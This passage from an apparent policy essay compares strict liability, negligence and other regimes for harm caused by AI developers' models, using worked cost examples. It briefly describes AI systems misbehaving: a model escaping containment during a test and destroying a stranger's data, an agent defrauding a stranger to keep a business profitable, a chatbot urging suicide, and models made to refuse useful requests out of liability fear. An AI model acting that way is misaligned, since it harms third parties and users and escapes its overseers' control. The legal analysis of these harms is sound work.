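Even a perfectly safe system could lead to lawsuits. A developer that spent $5 million defending each of 40 groundless suits a year would spend $200 million annually, as much as the precaution costs. Ramakrishnan warns that even negligence liability could discourage useful releases because of legal costs and court errors, and he suggests that judges may need to dismiss many weak claims early.

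Weil and Arnold accept that excessive litigation is a reasonable concern. They expect the problem to be least serious where the trigger for liability is clear and rare, as with extreme harms, and most serious where injuries are common even when everyone takes proper care, as in healthcare. They would also let developers and customers divide liability between themselves by contract, though not at the expense of third parties. Hanson added in 2024 that most of the extra damages should go to a much wider group than the victims, which would give plaintiffs less reason to gamble on weak claims.

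The argument that low risk makes liability cheap is therefore more convincing for a narrow law on rare, severe harms than for a broad one covering everything an AI system might do.

### Which disagreements liability can handle

When people disagree about how large a risk is, liability works best if the harms are fairly common and small enough for the developer to pay for. If an AI agent hacked ten hospitals in its first year and the victims won their cases, the developer would have to raise its estimate of the risk, however safe it had thought the agent was. The legislature would not have needed to decide beforehand how large the risk was, or which precautions work best, since each developer could choose its own.

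Liability can sometimes reduce the risk of extinction even when people disagree about how large that risk is. The LessWrong writer worries most about a lab whose insurer sees a 5 per cent chance that a new system will start a minor war, while the writer sees a 5 per cent chance that it will kill everyone. The insurer may be badly wrong about the worst case, but its premium would still push the lab towards greater safety. That would also reduce the risk of extinction if the precautions that prevent the war prevent extinction too.

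The hard case for liability is a developer that expects no serious accident, has an insurer or investors who agree, and gets no warning from smaller accidents. Weil concedes that liability would not prevent a disaster from a system that seemed safe given everything anyone could know, and he thinks no policy short of a ban would. But if officials or outside experts had good evidence of a danger that the developer and its backers dismissed, a rule requiring precautions could prevent the disaster, while the threat of damages probably would not.

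## Strict liability or negligence

Weil and Ramakrishnan agree that AI developers should face lawsuits, but they disagree about what a victim should have to prove. Weil would make frontier developers pay for harm however careful they were. Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make it easier for some victims to win. The choice matters most when a developer took every known precaution and its model still harmed a third party.

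Three cases show where the rules differ. In one, a chatbot urges a teenager to kill himself, and he does. In another, a model escapes from a test on its developer's own computers and destroys a stranger's data. In the third, which comes from Ramakrishnan, a model teaches a beginner to code so well that he breaks into a crypto wallet and steals the contents.

### What makes an activity abnormally dangerous

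US courts take their tests for abnormally dangerous activities mainly from the Restatements, which the American Law Institute publishes as guidance for judges. They are not law, but Ball notes that people often treat the 1998 one, on products liability, almost like a statute. Under the Second Restatement (1977), courts weigh six factors:

1. how high the risk of some harm to people, land or belongings is
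2. how great the harm is likely to be
3. whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
4. how uncommon the activity is
5. how unsuitable the activity is for the place
6. how far the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community

*I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) explains that a plaintiff doesn't need all six factors for strict liability, but that one alone is not enough. Most courts first ask whether reasonable care could have dealt with the risk. If it could, they apply negligence instead.

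The Third Restatement (2010) has only two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when people take reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Common usage therefore disqualifies an activity, whereas under the Second Restatement, which most courts still follow, it is only a factor against strict liability.

A court might distinguish between training a frontier model, releasing it and using it internally. Training alone does little harm, because a model can't hurt anyone until it acts or answers somebody. A plaintiff would have to argue that training creates something that may later escape or reach people who would misuse it.

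Releasing a model exposes many more people to risk. If Weil is right that nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, reasonable care cannot eliminate that risk. But under the six-factor test, a court would also weigh the model's value to the community, which is large if millions of people use it for ordinary work.

The best candidate for strict liability may be internal use of a powerful model that its developer does not yet consider safe to sell. Few companies do this, and the July 2026 escape showed that it can harm outsiders. A plaintiff would still have to show that better containment could not have dealt with the risk.

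Weil thinks frontier development clearly isn't in common usage for now, because it takes so much computing power. He expects the dispute to be about how much risk remains when developers take reasonable care.

Henson argues that some uses of AI already pass the six-factor test. Her main example is software that selected patients for extra medical care. It predicted how much patients would cost rather than how ill they were, and because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it ranked them below healthier white patients. Henson compares using this software to pumping propane into a storage tank, which one court held to be abnormally dangerous. Doctors could not see the training data, so they could not have removed the risk however careful they were, and even the software's creators did not know about the error.

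This example is weaker than it looks, because the software's makers could presumably have found the error before selling it by comparing its scores with the patients' health, as the researchers did. A plaintiff could sue for negligence over the failure to check. Henson's more general argument fits frontier models better. Their creators do not fully know what the models can do or how they reach their conclusions, so it is hard to say in advance what reasonable care would involve.

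For AI, Henson would also drop the factors about place and common usage. Place is hardly relevant to software that people can use anywhere. Dropping common usage would matter more, especially in a court that follows the Third Restatement.

### Harm that no known precaution would prevent

Weil makes a more fundamental objection to negligence in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes and answers. Weil argues that under negligence a court asks only which extra precaution the defendant should have taken. If a model causes harm through behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent", there was no such precaution, and the victim loses. In his view, the victim also cannot win by arguing that the developer should not have built the model, provided the developer built it carefully.

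Economists distinguish between care levels and activity levels. A truck driver who takes a long scenic route to the grocery store puts more pedestrians at risk than one who goes straight there. As long as he drives carefully, hardly any judge would let a jury find him negligent for choosing the longer route. Under strict liability he would pay for any accident he caused, so he would take that route only if the view was worth the extra risk to other people.

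The same problem can arise in the earlier hospital example, where $200,000 of expected harm remained each year after the developer installed the $300,000 containment system. Suppose the agent benefits only the developer, earning it $450,000 a year before these costs. Under negligence, the developer pays only for the containment system, so it releases the agent and makes $150,000. Under strict liability, it would also pay for the remaining harm and lose $50,000, so it keeps the agent off the market. That is the better result, because the agent costs society $500,000 a year and is worth only $450,000. But if outsiders also gained more than $50,000 a year from the agent, strict liability would block a worthwhile product.

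### Can releasing a model be negligent?

Ramakrishnan thinks Weil has misdescribed negligence law. The release of a risky model could be described as too much of a dangerous activity, or equally as a lack of care in releasing models. Either way, courts can find a defendant negligent for doing something that nobody can do without unreasonable risk. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 British case, a judge wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

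On this view, a court in the hospital example could ask whether the developer should have released the agent at all. Since the agent costs more than it is worth, the court could find the release negligent despite the containment system. Negligence would then give the same result as strict liability, but only if the court could work out what the agent was worth, a calculation that strict liability leaves to the developer.

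Ramakrishnan concedes that courts sometimes dismiss such claims because they defer to social norms or doubt their own competence, but he doesn't expect them to do so often for AI. People accept the ordinary risks of driving, but they have not accepted that a company may release a dangerous system because its behaviour is hard to predict. Under typical jury instructions, jurors also decide whether the defendant was reasonably careful, with no mention of activity levels.

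Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had answered a suit over dangerous model behaviour by calling the behaviour impossible to predict or prevent. Each had said instead that it took reasonable precautions. When the estate of Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged the teenager's suicide, OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health, and had built in guardrails. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that admitted it could not control the danger would risk punitive damages.

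Ramakrishnan is right that negligence can apply to the decision to release a model. But the Pennsylvania standard is hard to meet, because a general-purpose model that helps millions of people and harms a few is not too harmful for anyone to use. The early lawsuits are also limited evidence, since they show which defence developers prefer but not what happens when a jury believes it. If a developer tested its model as well as anyone could and reasonably judged that the benefits justified the remaining risk, it would owe the victim nothing. Weil objects to this result, which is how negligence is supposed to work.

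### Why courts may refuse to apply strict liability

A judge who preferred Weil's rule might still struggle to adopt it. Courts have generally refused to apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. The Third Restatement gives the example of guns, where the danger comes from improper use and not from the sale. This comparison works well for a model that a criminal misuses, but less well for an agent that hacks a hospital unprompted. It does not apply to a model that escapes from the developer's laboratory, because the developer was the one using it.

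Ramakrishnan also expects the common-usage condition to become harder to satisfy as more companies learn to build dangerous models. In April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that Chinese open-source models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within 18 months. Whether the activity qualified as common would depend largely on whether a court counted the companies that train such models or the people who use them. If courts came to treat frontier development as common, developers might escape strict liability as the danger spread.

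Strict liability could be limited to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and not cover useful ones, such as sending email efficiently. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could draw this line. A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems abnormally dangerous, but it is less clear whether the same is true of one that can find flaws in complicated code, or only in simple code. These abilities differ mainly in how much risk they create, so a court would have to judge risk much as it does under negligence.

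In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue instead proposes varying the rule by type of AI. For some types, a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation would replace state tort claims. For financial and legal AI, he would largely keep existing tort law and fiduciary duties. This approach is easier to apply to specialised products than to a frontier model, which may both give financial advice and control a computer.

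A legislature could avoid these difficulties by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill does for the development, training and release of frontier models. Ramakrishnan would still object on policy grounds, because he thinks strict liability discourages useful releases and gives developers less reason than negligence does to be careful about harms larger than their assets.

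### Letting a jury infer negligence

Ramakrishnan accepts that a negligence standard can put too heavy a burden on some victims. If a chatbot urges a boy to kill himself, his family can probably find evidence of carelessness eventually. But the search costs money and may fail, which lowers the settlement the family can expect and could stop them from suing.

He proposes a malfunction doctrine to deal with this. Once the plaintiff showed that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the judge would have to let the jury decide whether the developer was careless. The jury could find that it was without expert testimony or any other evidence of breach. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. The plaintiff would still have to prove causation and harm.

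Courts already do something similar under a doctrine called res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". One version requires the plaintiff to show that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. That version would fit AI poorly, because the developer of an openly released model no longer controls it. Ramakrishnan prefers the Third Restatement's version, in which the jury may infer negligence if that type of accident ordinarily results from negligence by people like the defendant.

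A malfunction is harder to define. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could look for behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or that violates clear expectations of safety. He also mentions behaviour that goes against the developer's specific intentions.

Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, identifies a problem with using the developer's intentions in strict products liability. Developers usually write safety goals as absolutes, such as "do not crash", so every crash departs from what the developer intended, however carefully it designed the system. Geistfeld calls the result a "perfection tax" because it penalises companies for adding safety measures. He would have courts ask instead whether the system was more dangerous than consumers would expect after an adequate warning.

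The tax would be lighter under Ramakrishnan's doctrine, since a developer could still persuade the jury it had been careful. Geistfeld's test may also work badly for outsiders such as the hospital, which was not a consumer and never saw a warning. Ramakrishnan cites a 1998 case in which a court dismissed a claim against a fertiliser manufacturer after someone made its product into a weapon. The plaintiff could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect.

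A malfunction doctrine would help victims prove breach, but it would not help those to whom the developer owes no duty. Suppose a user tells an agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent defrauds a stranger to do so. Because the stranger has lost only money, the developer owes the stranger no duty under ordinary negligence law, even if it carelessly failed to test the agent for dishonesty. Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a stock trader who carelessly lets a talking parrot escape. People who lose money by acting on the bird's remarks about the market cannot sue the trader.

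Ramakrishnan argues that courts should recognise a new duty to take care not to release agents that commit acts that would be serious crimes or intentional torts if a person committed them. As a partial precedent, he cites a 2023 decision by New York's highest court, which allowed outsiders to sue an investment bank for negligently supervising an employee who had defrauded them. The bank knew, or should have known, that this employee might commit fraud. Ramakrishnan argues that developers likewise know that models can be deceptive. He also argues that developers have a closer connection to an agent they made than an employer has to someone it hired.

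These changes would bring negligence much closer to strict liability when a model behaves egregiously, and Ramakrishnan is even open to strict products liability in those cases. The main disagreement with Weil would then be about less obvious failures, and about developers that could convince a jury they had been careful. But Ramakrishnan's version would also need courts to change the law, and nobody knows how many would.

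### What products liability and vicarious liability would add

If chatbots count as products, the family in the suicide case could sue without relying on negligence. The Florida court that let the Character Technologies suit go forward held that the company's chatbot was a product. This advantage may be smaller than it sounds, because the 1998 Restatement on products liability moved the test for design defects towards a comparison of risks and benefits that resembles negligence.

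Products liability also leaves out many of the ways in which a frontier model could do harm. Because it applies only when someone has sold or distributed a product, Ramakrishnan argues that it would not cover:

- an insider who steals a poorly guarded model
- a foreign spy who intercepts a copy on its way to a government laboratory
- a private tester who lets a criminal take the model
- a model that the developer uses only inside the company

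An open release would probably fall outside it too, unless the developer had a commercial motive.

Courts could stretch the rules to cover these cases, but the results might be odd. Everyone in a product's chain of distribution can be liable for its defects. If a free release counted as distribution, a hobbyist who built a free app on a defective model might be liable along with the company that trained it.

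Products liability can also focus jurors on the wrong issue. In some California design cases, they must consider whether a safer alternative design was feasible and what it would have cost. But developers set a model's parameters through training rather than choosing each one, and the real failure may have been too little testing or an employee who missed a warning. Under negligence, jurors can consider all of this in deciding whether the developer took reasonable care.

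Vicarious liability would fill a different gap. If the law treated an agent's fraud as a tort and held its developer liable, the defrauded stranger could recover the money without showing that the developer was careless. But an employer is liable only for what an employee does within the scope of the job. If a user sends an agent to buy party supplies and it defrauds someone in an unrelated conversation, the fraud may fall outside that scope. And once a stranger has downloaded an open model, it no longer acts for its developer, just as a charity that trains young people for work isn't responsible for what they do in later jobs.

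It would also be difficult to decide whether a model had been negligent. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user asks whether a mushroom is safe to eat, and the model wrongly answers yes. A court might call the model negligent if it made the answer up, but the model may have behaved reasonably if it relied on a faulty database that its developer supplied. The harm to the user is the same in either case, and the test should be whether the developer was careless.

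Comparing models with people won't always reveal negligence. If nearly all competent doctors use the same diagnostic model, their error rate will be close to the model's, so the model will never look negligent by comparison.

### The three cases under each rule

The table shows whether the developer would have to pay, assuming that the victim can prove causation.

| Rule | Chatbot urges suicide | Model teaches a thief | Model escapes from a test |
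|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for all harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Probably not | Probably not | Possibly |
| Ordinary negligence | If the family proves carelessness | Almost certainly not | If the victim proves carelessness |
| Negligence with the malfunction doctrine | Jury may infer carelessness | Almost certainly not | Jury may infer carelessness |
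| Products liability | If the chatbot is a defective product | No, because there is no defect | No, because there was no sale |
| Vicarious liability | Possibly | No | Possibly |

In the suicide case, the malfunction doctrine gives the family most of what strict liability would. Ramakrishnan contrasts this case with one in which a lawyer truthfully tells a chatbot that he is researching AI and suicide, receives factual answers, and later uses them to kill himself. Strict liability for all harm would make the developer pay, but under the malfunction doctrine the lawyer's family would still need evidence of carelessness, because the chatbot did nothing egregious.

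The coding case is a good reason to reject strict liability for all harm. The model did its job well, and Ramakrishnan thinks virtually all courts would refuse to make its developer pay. A human teacher would not normally be liable either, so vicarious liability gives no basis for holding the developer liable. Weil's narrower rule can avoid the problem if it covers only harm from the capabilities that make a model abnormally dangerous, which do not include teaching someone to code.

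When a model escapes from a test and hacks someone's computer, the victim has no claim in products liability, and vicarious liability may fail if the hacking was not part of the model's task. The malfunction doctrine would help, since hacking is a crime when a person does it. But if the model only read the victim's files, the cost of investigating the break-in would be a purely financial loss. The victim would also need the new duty that Ramakrishnan proposes, and courts would have to borrow that duty from the federal law against computer hacking.

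Suppose, finally, that the escaped model did destroy the data, and that the developer convinces the jury that its containment was as good as anyone knew how to build. Under strict liability, the developer would still have to pay. Under negligence, the victim could win only by persuading the jury that the developer should not have run the test at all, which would be hard if the test was meant to find out whether the model was dangerous.

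## Misuse, lost benefits and the cost to innovation

If a developer pays for all the harm its model does while others get much of the benefit, it may hold back products that would do more good than harm. Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful objection to strict liability. He thinks it applies especially to frontier models, because general-purpose technologies, such as computers and the internet, tend to benefit many people who never pay the makers.

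In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), Shavell describes a blasting company whose jobs each do $5,000 of harm and bring outsiders $1,000 of benefit. The company should therefore pay $4,000 per job. Under strict liability it pays $5,000, so it does slightly too little blasting, while under negligence a careful company pays nothing, so it does far too much.

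Strict liability comes closer to the ideal in that example. But if outsiders gained $4,000 from each job, the right charge would be $1,000, so strict liability would be $4,000 too high and negligence $1,000 too low. If demand falls steadily as the price rises, negligence does better once the outside benefit exceeds half of the harm that remains after reasonable care.

The objection therefore depends on who gets the benefits of AI. Weil thinks developers and their customers get most of them, so little would go to anyone else. Ramakrishnan thinks a great deal goes to everyone else, but neither gives a figure.

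### Refusals as well as releases

Instead of withdrawing a model, a developer can reduce its liability by making the model refuse more requests. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a user who asks which doses of a common medicine are safe. Most people who ask this want to avoid an overdose, but a few intend to take one.

Suppose an answer is worth $3 to the average person who asks, and one answer in 10 million leads to a death. If a life is valued at $10 million, the expected harm is $1 per answer, which is less than the benefit, so the model should answer. But users pay a flat subscription, and each answer earns the developer perhaps 5 cents in customer loyalty. If the developer had to pay for every death, it would lose 95 cents on each answer and would do better to make the model refuse. The developer receives little even of the customer's own benefit, because users can't pay an extra dollar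 for a single answer.

In another of Ramakrishnan's cases, a chatbot suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, and the patient dies. Suppose the doctors in a group of hospitals miss 100 fatal illnesses a year. With the chatbot's help they miss 60, including 10 where it led a doctor away from the right answer. Under strict liability the developer would owe $100 million for those 10 deaths, while the 50 patients the chatbot helped save would owe the developer nothing. The hospitals might pay more for the chatbot because of this benefit, but probably not the full value of the lives saved. Ramakrishnan would accept liability without proof of fault if the chatbot had plainly malfunctioned, for instance by inventing facts.

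In his third case, a university carelessly retrains a copy of a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would make the original developer pay unless the developer had some reason to expect carelessness. Courts have similarly refused to hold makers of sound components strictly liable for defective products that other companies built with them, partly because nobody could insure against every possible use. That reason applies even more strongly to a frontier model, which has far more possible uses than a component such as a valve.

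Making the developer pay could also weaken the university's incentive to take care. National Law Review's *The Perils of Premature AI Regulation* (2025) cites work by Eric Helland and colleagues showing that when a producer and a distributor share liability, increasing the producer's liability can make the distributor less cautious.

Strict liability still has one advantage here, because a developer that had to pay damages for every overdose might look for a better precaution than refusing everyone, such as a way of recognising users in distress. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer could be negligent for leaving out monitoring that was readily available, but a court is less likely to notice that a precaution is missing if nobody has built it yet.

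He also argues that a developer's interests will match society's if the developer pays only for answers it was not justified in giving. This is true if courts can identify those answers. He suggests early dismissals as a remedy for court errors and legal costs. These have precedents, such as rulings that car dealers need not check whether customers have a driving licence. He rejects as indefensible the view, which he attributes to some in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse.

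### Paying for the benefits separately

Shavell would solve the blasting problem by keeping strict liability and paying the company a $1,000 subsidy for each job, which brings the net charge to the correct $4,000. Weil takes the same approach to AI. He points out that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to AI subsidies, so excusing developers from paying for harm would add another, poorly targeted one. He would consider excusing them only if making them bear the risk eliminated benefits to others that outweighed the harm it prevented, and if there were no more precise way to reward those benefits.

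Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy does not change what a model refuses. The table applies his point to the medicine question.

| Policy | Developer's expected gain per answer | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | −$0.95 | Refuses |
| Strict liability and a $500 million grant for releasing the model | −$0.95 | Refuses |
| Strict liability and a payment of $2.95 per answer | $2.00 | Answers |
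| Negligence, if courts consider the answer reasonable | $0.05 | Answers |

The grant might persuade the developer to release the model, but the developer keeps the money whether or not the model answers a request. Only a payment tied to the answer would give the developer a reason to let the model respond. Officials would have to set these payments for countless kinds of request, and Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature would create such a scheme or that an agency could run it.

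He also considers having the government reimburse developers after they lose in court. That would amount to a public compensation scheme for injuries caused by AI, and he sees no reason to make victims win a tort suit before they can claim from it.

Ramakrishnan's argument is the stronger one on refusals. Subsidies are still reasonable for large decisions, such as whether to build a medical model. But applying negligence requires much of the same information as a targeted subsidy, because a court must know how valuable an answer was to decide whether giving it was reasonable. Courts have to assess only the few answers that lead to lawsuits, although developers must guess how a court would rule on all the others.

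### Limiting strict liability

If strict liability covered only harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, as Weil proposes, it would not apply to medicine doses, diagnoses or careless retraining, and the objection would be much weaker for everyday uses.

It would still apply to cyber work, where the same ability is often both dangerous and useful. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that one of its models had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Defenders can repair such flaws and attackers can exploit them. A strictly liable developer has a strong incentive to refuse a request for code that would expose a flaw, even if the user is probably a security tester.

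Developers can partly avoid this problem by checking who their users are. Anthropic gave a powerful recent model to organizations responsible for critical infrastructure before releasing it more widely, and OpenAI lets users verify their identity to do riskier security work. Strict liability would encourage more of this screening, although amateur researchers without credentials might lose access.

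Strict liability could instead cover only harm to third parties. That would exclude a user who takes an overdose, but not a patient whose doctor consulted the chatbot. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design would narrow liability further. The injured third party would have to show that the system's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor anyone who modified the model intended that conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it.

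Under this test, a wrong diagnosis that a careful doctor might also have made would not make the developer liable. The university would probably be liable for retraining the model badly, since it could have foreseen the result. The bill would therefore not hold the developer liable in nearly all of Ramakrishnan's examples. But the developer would also not be liable when a criminal deliberately used the model to hurt someone, and many criminals cannot pay damages.

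### Can contracts do the work?

Dean Ball would use contracts to handle most harm between developers and their customers. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he imagines AI systems negotiating terms for both sides, with the price depending on how risky the work is. A developer might offer a florist generous compensation for an AI agent's mistakes, and a hospital much less. Legislators could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance. Developers who took part would get a shield against tort claims.

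Setting liability by contract could work well for a florist whose AI agent ordered 10,000 roses instead of 100. The contract would specify what the developer owed, and nobody would have to go to court.

In the comments on Hyperdimensional, the newsletter where Ball published the proposal, one reader objected that a bystander has signed no contract. Another, apparently Weil, was willing to let contracts handle harm to users. But he did not see how they could settle who pays when a system hurts a bystander in a way its user could not have foreseen, or when someone who misused the system has no money.

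Ball answered that contracts can include payments to third parties. He suspects that harm to completely uninvolved people is fairly rare, and he thinks AI safety advocates focus too much on it and too little on the risks that ordinary businesses face now. He accepts that contracts alone would not deal with catastrophes.

In the hospital case, the debt-collection firm and the developer could have agreed to compensate anyone their agent injured. But the hospital would have had no part in the negotiation, and both companies would have saved money by promising it little. If the shield covered the hospital's claim, the hospital would get only what the companies had chosen to offer, unless legislators set a high minimum. Ball and Weil would have little left to disagree about if the shield covered only customers' claims.

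### Fifty states and small developers

Kevin Frazier's main concern is who would make the rules. When AI Frontiers published his *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), legislators were considering more than 1,000 AI bills, mostly in the states. Developers sell the same model across the country, so each new state law would add to their legal costs. Large labs already have compliance teams, but a small company may not be able to follow dozens of sets of rules with vague standards such as "unreasonable risk". Frazier also expects some companies to produce paperwork instead of making their systems safer. He nevertheless calls the suit against Character Technologies "unquestionably warranted".

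Weil replied the following week that strict liability has no compliance rules that could vary between states, because a developer owes compensation if its system causes harm, whichever tests it ran or forms it filed. He added that the basic elements of negligence are much the same everywhere. He would accept a federal liability law, but not a moratorium that removed state rules without replacing them.

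This is a good answer to the worry about contradictory requirements, because a developer can pay damages in Rhode Island without breaking any law in Texas. But states could still differ on which harms count, how large awards can be, and whether the developer or the company that modified the model must pay.

Weil's answer is also weaker for small companies. Spending $5 million to defend a lawsuit is a minor expense for a leading lab but could bankrupt a start-up, even if it wins. Few start-ups train frontier models, but many build on them. In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, Lyons (2025) expects special liability for AI to discourage people from using it and to favour well-funded organisations over start-ups and nonprofits. He objects to singling out AI, so his argument is weaker against ordinary negligence law.

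The Senate rejected the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) sees continuing pressure to move power to the federal government. According to The Fulcrum, the White House and Congress introduced new proposals for a national standard in March 2026.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight release, in which a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, is a hard case for every liability rule. The developer can no longer watch how people use the model, block a dangerous user or correct a flaw it discovers later. Malicious users can easily remove the safeguards. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its models to build a biological weapon.

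But outsiders also receive an unusually large share of the benefits of open models. Independent researchers can examine an open model's internals, which they generally cannot do through a company's ordinary online service. Ramakrishnan notes that open models may also weaken the largest companies' hold on the market and spread American technology abroad, though they could strengthen hostile governments too. He argues that even someone who wanted all frontier development to stop might favour some open releases while it continued, because of the safety research they allow.

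A developer that gives its model away cannot raise the price to cover expected damages. Strict liability could therefore end open release of the most capable models, even if the benefits outweighed the harm. A subsidy would suit open release better than it suits refusals, because there is only one decision to reward. But someone would still have to estimate the value of everything strangers might do with the model.

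Under negligence, a court could ask whether the developer should have given the parameters only to vetted researchers. That is a sensible question, but a jury might have to weigh scientific research against competition and national security to answer it. The security benefits of open release are also uncertain. The US cybersecurity agency wrote in 2024 that most security specialists think openly published security tools help defenders more than attackers. Ramakrishnan says it is still unclear whether the same is true of AI models.

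### Evidence from vaccines and medical devices

In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, Ball uses the example of vaccines to warn that liability can harm a useful industry. Congress responded in 1986 with a scheme that compensates people injured by certain vaccines without proof of fault and protects manufacturers from many lawsuits. Ramakrishnan quotes the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who wrote in 2015 that shielding manufacturers had revitalised the market. Research flourished, several new vaccines won approval, and prices partly stabilised.

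Ball gives no count of the companies that left, and a recovery after 1986 does not prove that the shield caused all of it. Vaccines protect people who never take them, so they fit Ramakrishnan's argument about outside benefits unusually well. Congress paired the shield with a compensation scheme, so the example does not support leaving people harmed by AI uncompensated.

Medical devices provide better data. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020 and examined 37 large groups of lawsuits against 16 of them, covering 215,483 cases. Each group of lawsuits typically lasted about seven years. During that time, the defendants introduced new products in the affected category at a rate about 40 per cent lower. Their competitors in that category also slowed down, but by less.

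The slowdown ended soon after the litigation did. It did not spread to other types of device, and the companies did not file fewer patents. Devices introduced after the lawsuits had fewer and less severe reported problems than those introduced before, so patients may have been better off without some of the devices that were not introduced during the slowdown. The study suggests that lawsuits can make ordinary products safer, but it does not test whether liability does much to make companies prevent catastrophes, which Ball doubts.

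Galasso and Luo studied companies that had already been sued. Two earlier studies they cite looked at companies facing a higher risk of lawsuits, before any suit occurred, and linked that risk to more research and patenting.

Raising suppliers' liability risk had a worse effect. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, examined a sudden rise in the risk facing US companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. Innovation in implants fell sharply, but they found no significant change in polymer patents. If AI followed the same pattern, liability for base models might barely slow the leading labs but greatly slow the hospitals and start-ups that build on their models. The comparison is imperfect because a frontier developer usually has much more at stake in its model than a chemical company has in the small amount of plastic that goes into implants.

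Nobody appears to have measured how liability affects the release of AI models, how many useful requests it leads them to refuse, or how much of their benefit goes to outsiders. Some figures in the political debate come from other fields. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a projected cost of $98 billion to $112 billion a year from the lack of a uniform federal privacy law, and a study in which regulatory costs reduced innovation across the economy by 5.4 per cent. Neither figure is an estimate of what AI liability would cost. At least one leading developer recognises the problem of excessive caution. In its published principles for its models, Anthropic praises the kind of friend who gives real information instead of "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability".

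## Harms larger than a developer can pay for

Strict liability may make a developer too cautious about everyday requests and still not cautious enough about a disaster. A disaster could cause more harm than the company can pay for, and its shareholders don't normally have to cover the rest. Friedman (2025) explains in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that this "judgment-proof problem" leaves developers with too little reason to take care and victims with too little compensation.

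A company with few assets can be unable to pay for even ordinary harm. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes this problem among start-ups that sell AI legal advice. A leading developer would face it only after a disaster, and bankruptcy would then limit what it pays, much as the Price-Anderson Act limits what nuclear operators pay. *Catastrophic Liability* points out that the nuclear limit does nothing to reduce the risk of harm.

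Weil notes in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that human extinction would leave no one to bring a lawsuit, and that a lesser catastrophe might leave no working courts. In either case the developer would pay nothing, so the threat of damages gives it no reason to take care, under strict liability or negligence. Its employees would still want to stay alive. But at $10 million per life, the lives of 5,000 employees are worth $50 billion, while extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. A company could therefore fully account for its employees' lives and still take far too large a risk.

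### A developer with $5 billion

Ramakrishnan gives an example with less extreme numbers. A developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $200 billion disaster and can choose among three safety regimes. He doesn't calculate the totals below, but they follow from his figures. Each is the cost of the regime plus the expected loss, which is the probability of disaster multiplied by $200 billion for society but by only $5 billion for the developer.

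| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total for society | Total for a strictly liable developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but the developer picks the basic one, which saves it $145 million and leaves society $1.61 billion worse off. Liability still has some effect, since the developer would spend nothing without it.

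The developer would make the right choice with much less than $200 billion to lose. It would pick the advanced regime if it had more than $8 billion to lose, and the comprehensive one if it had more than $37.5 billion. The second threshold is less than a fifth of the harm only because the example offers so few options. If another $60 million would cut the chance of disaster from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent, society would gain $100 million, but a developer with $37.5 billion to lose would gain less than $19 million and would not spend the money.

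### Does negligence do better?

Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule often gives a company better incentives when the harm could bankrupt it, because taking reasonable care can protect it from bankruptcy even if the disaster happens.

Whether this works in his example depends on what courts demand. If they consider the advanced regime reasonable, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is better than the $60 million it expects to lose with the basic regime. Negligence then produces more care than strict liability. But if courts demand the comprehensive regime, the developer must spend $200 million to escape liability. It would instead keep the basic regime and accept the expected loss of $60 million, as it would under strict liability. It would comply only if it had more than $30 billion to lose, which is only a little less than the $37.5 billion required under strict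 liability.

So a court that correctly identified the best regime would get less safety than one that chose the second best. A judge who knew the developer's finances might deliberately require less care, but negligence law doesn't normally adjust the standard of care to the defendant's wealth.

Developers also can't be sure what a jury will think. If a jury would never accept the basic regime as careful enough, this developer would upgrade to the advanced one only if it thought a jury was more than 60 per cent likely to accept that. This is a problem for Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, which lets juries infer carelessness from a model's egregious behaviour. He says a developer would keep a meaningful but small chance of persuading the jury that it had been careful, but a small chance would not be enough to make this developer upgrade.

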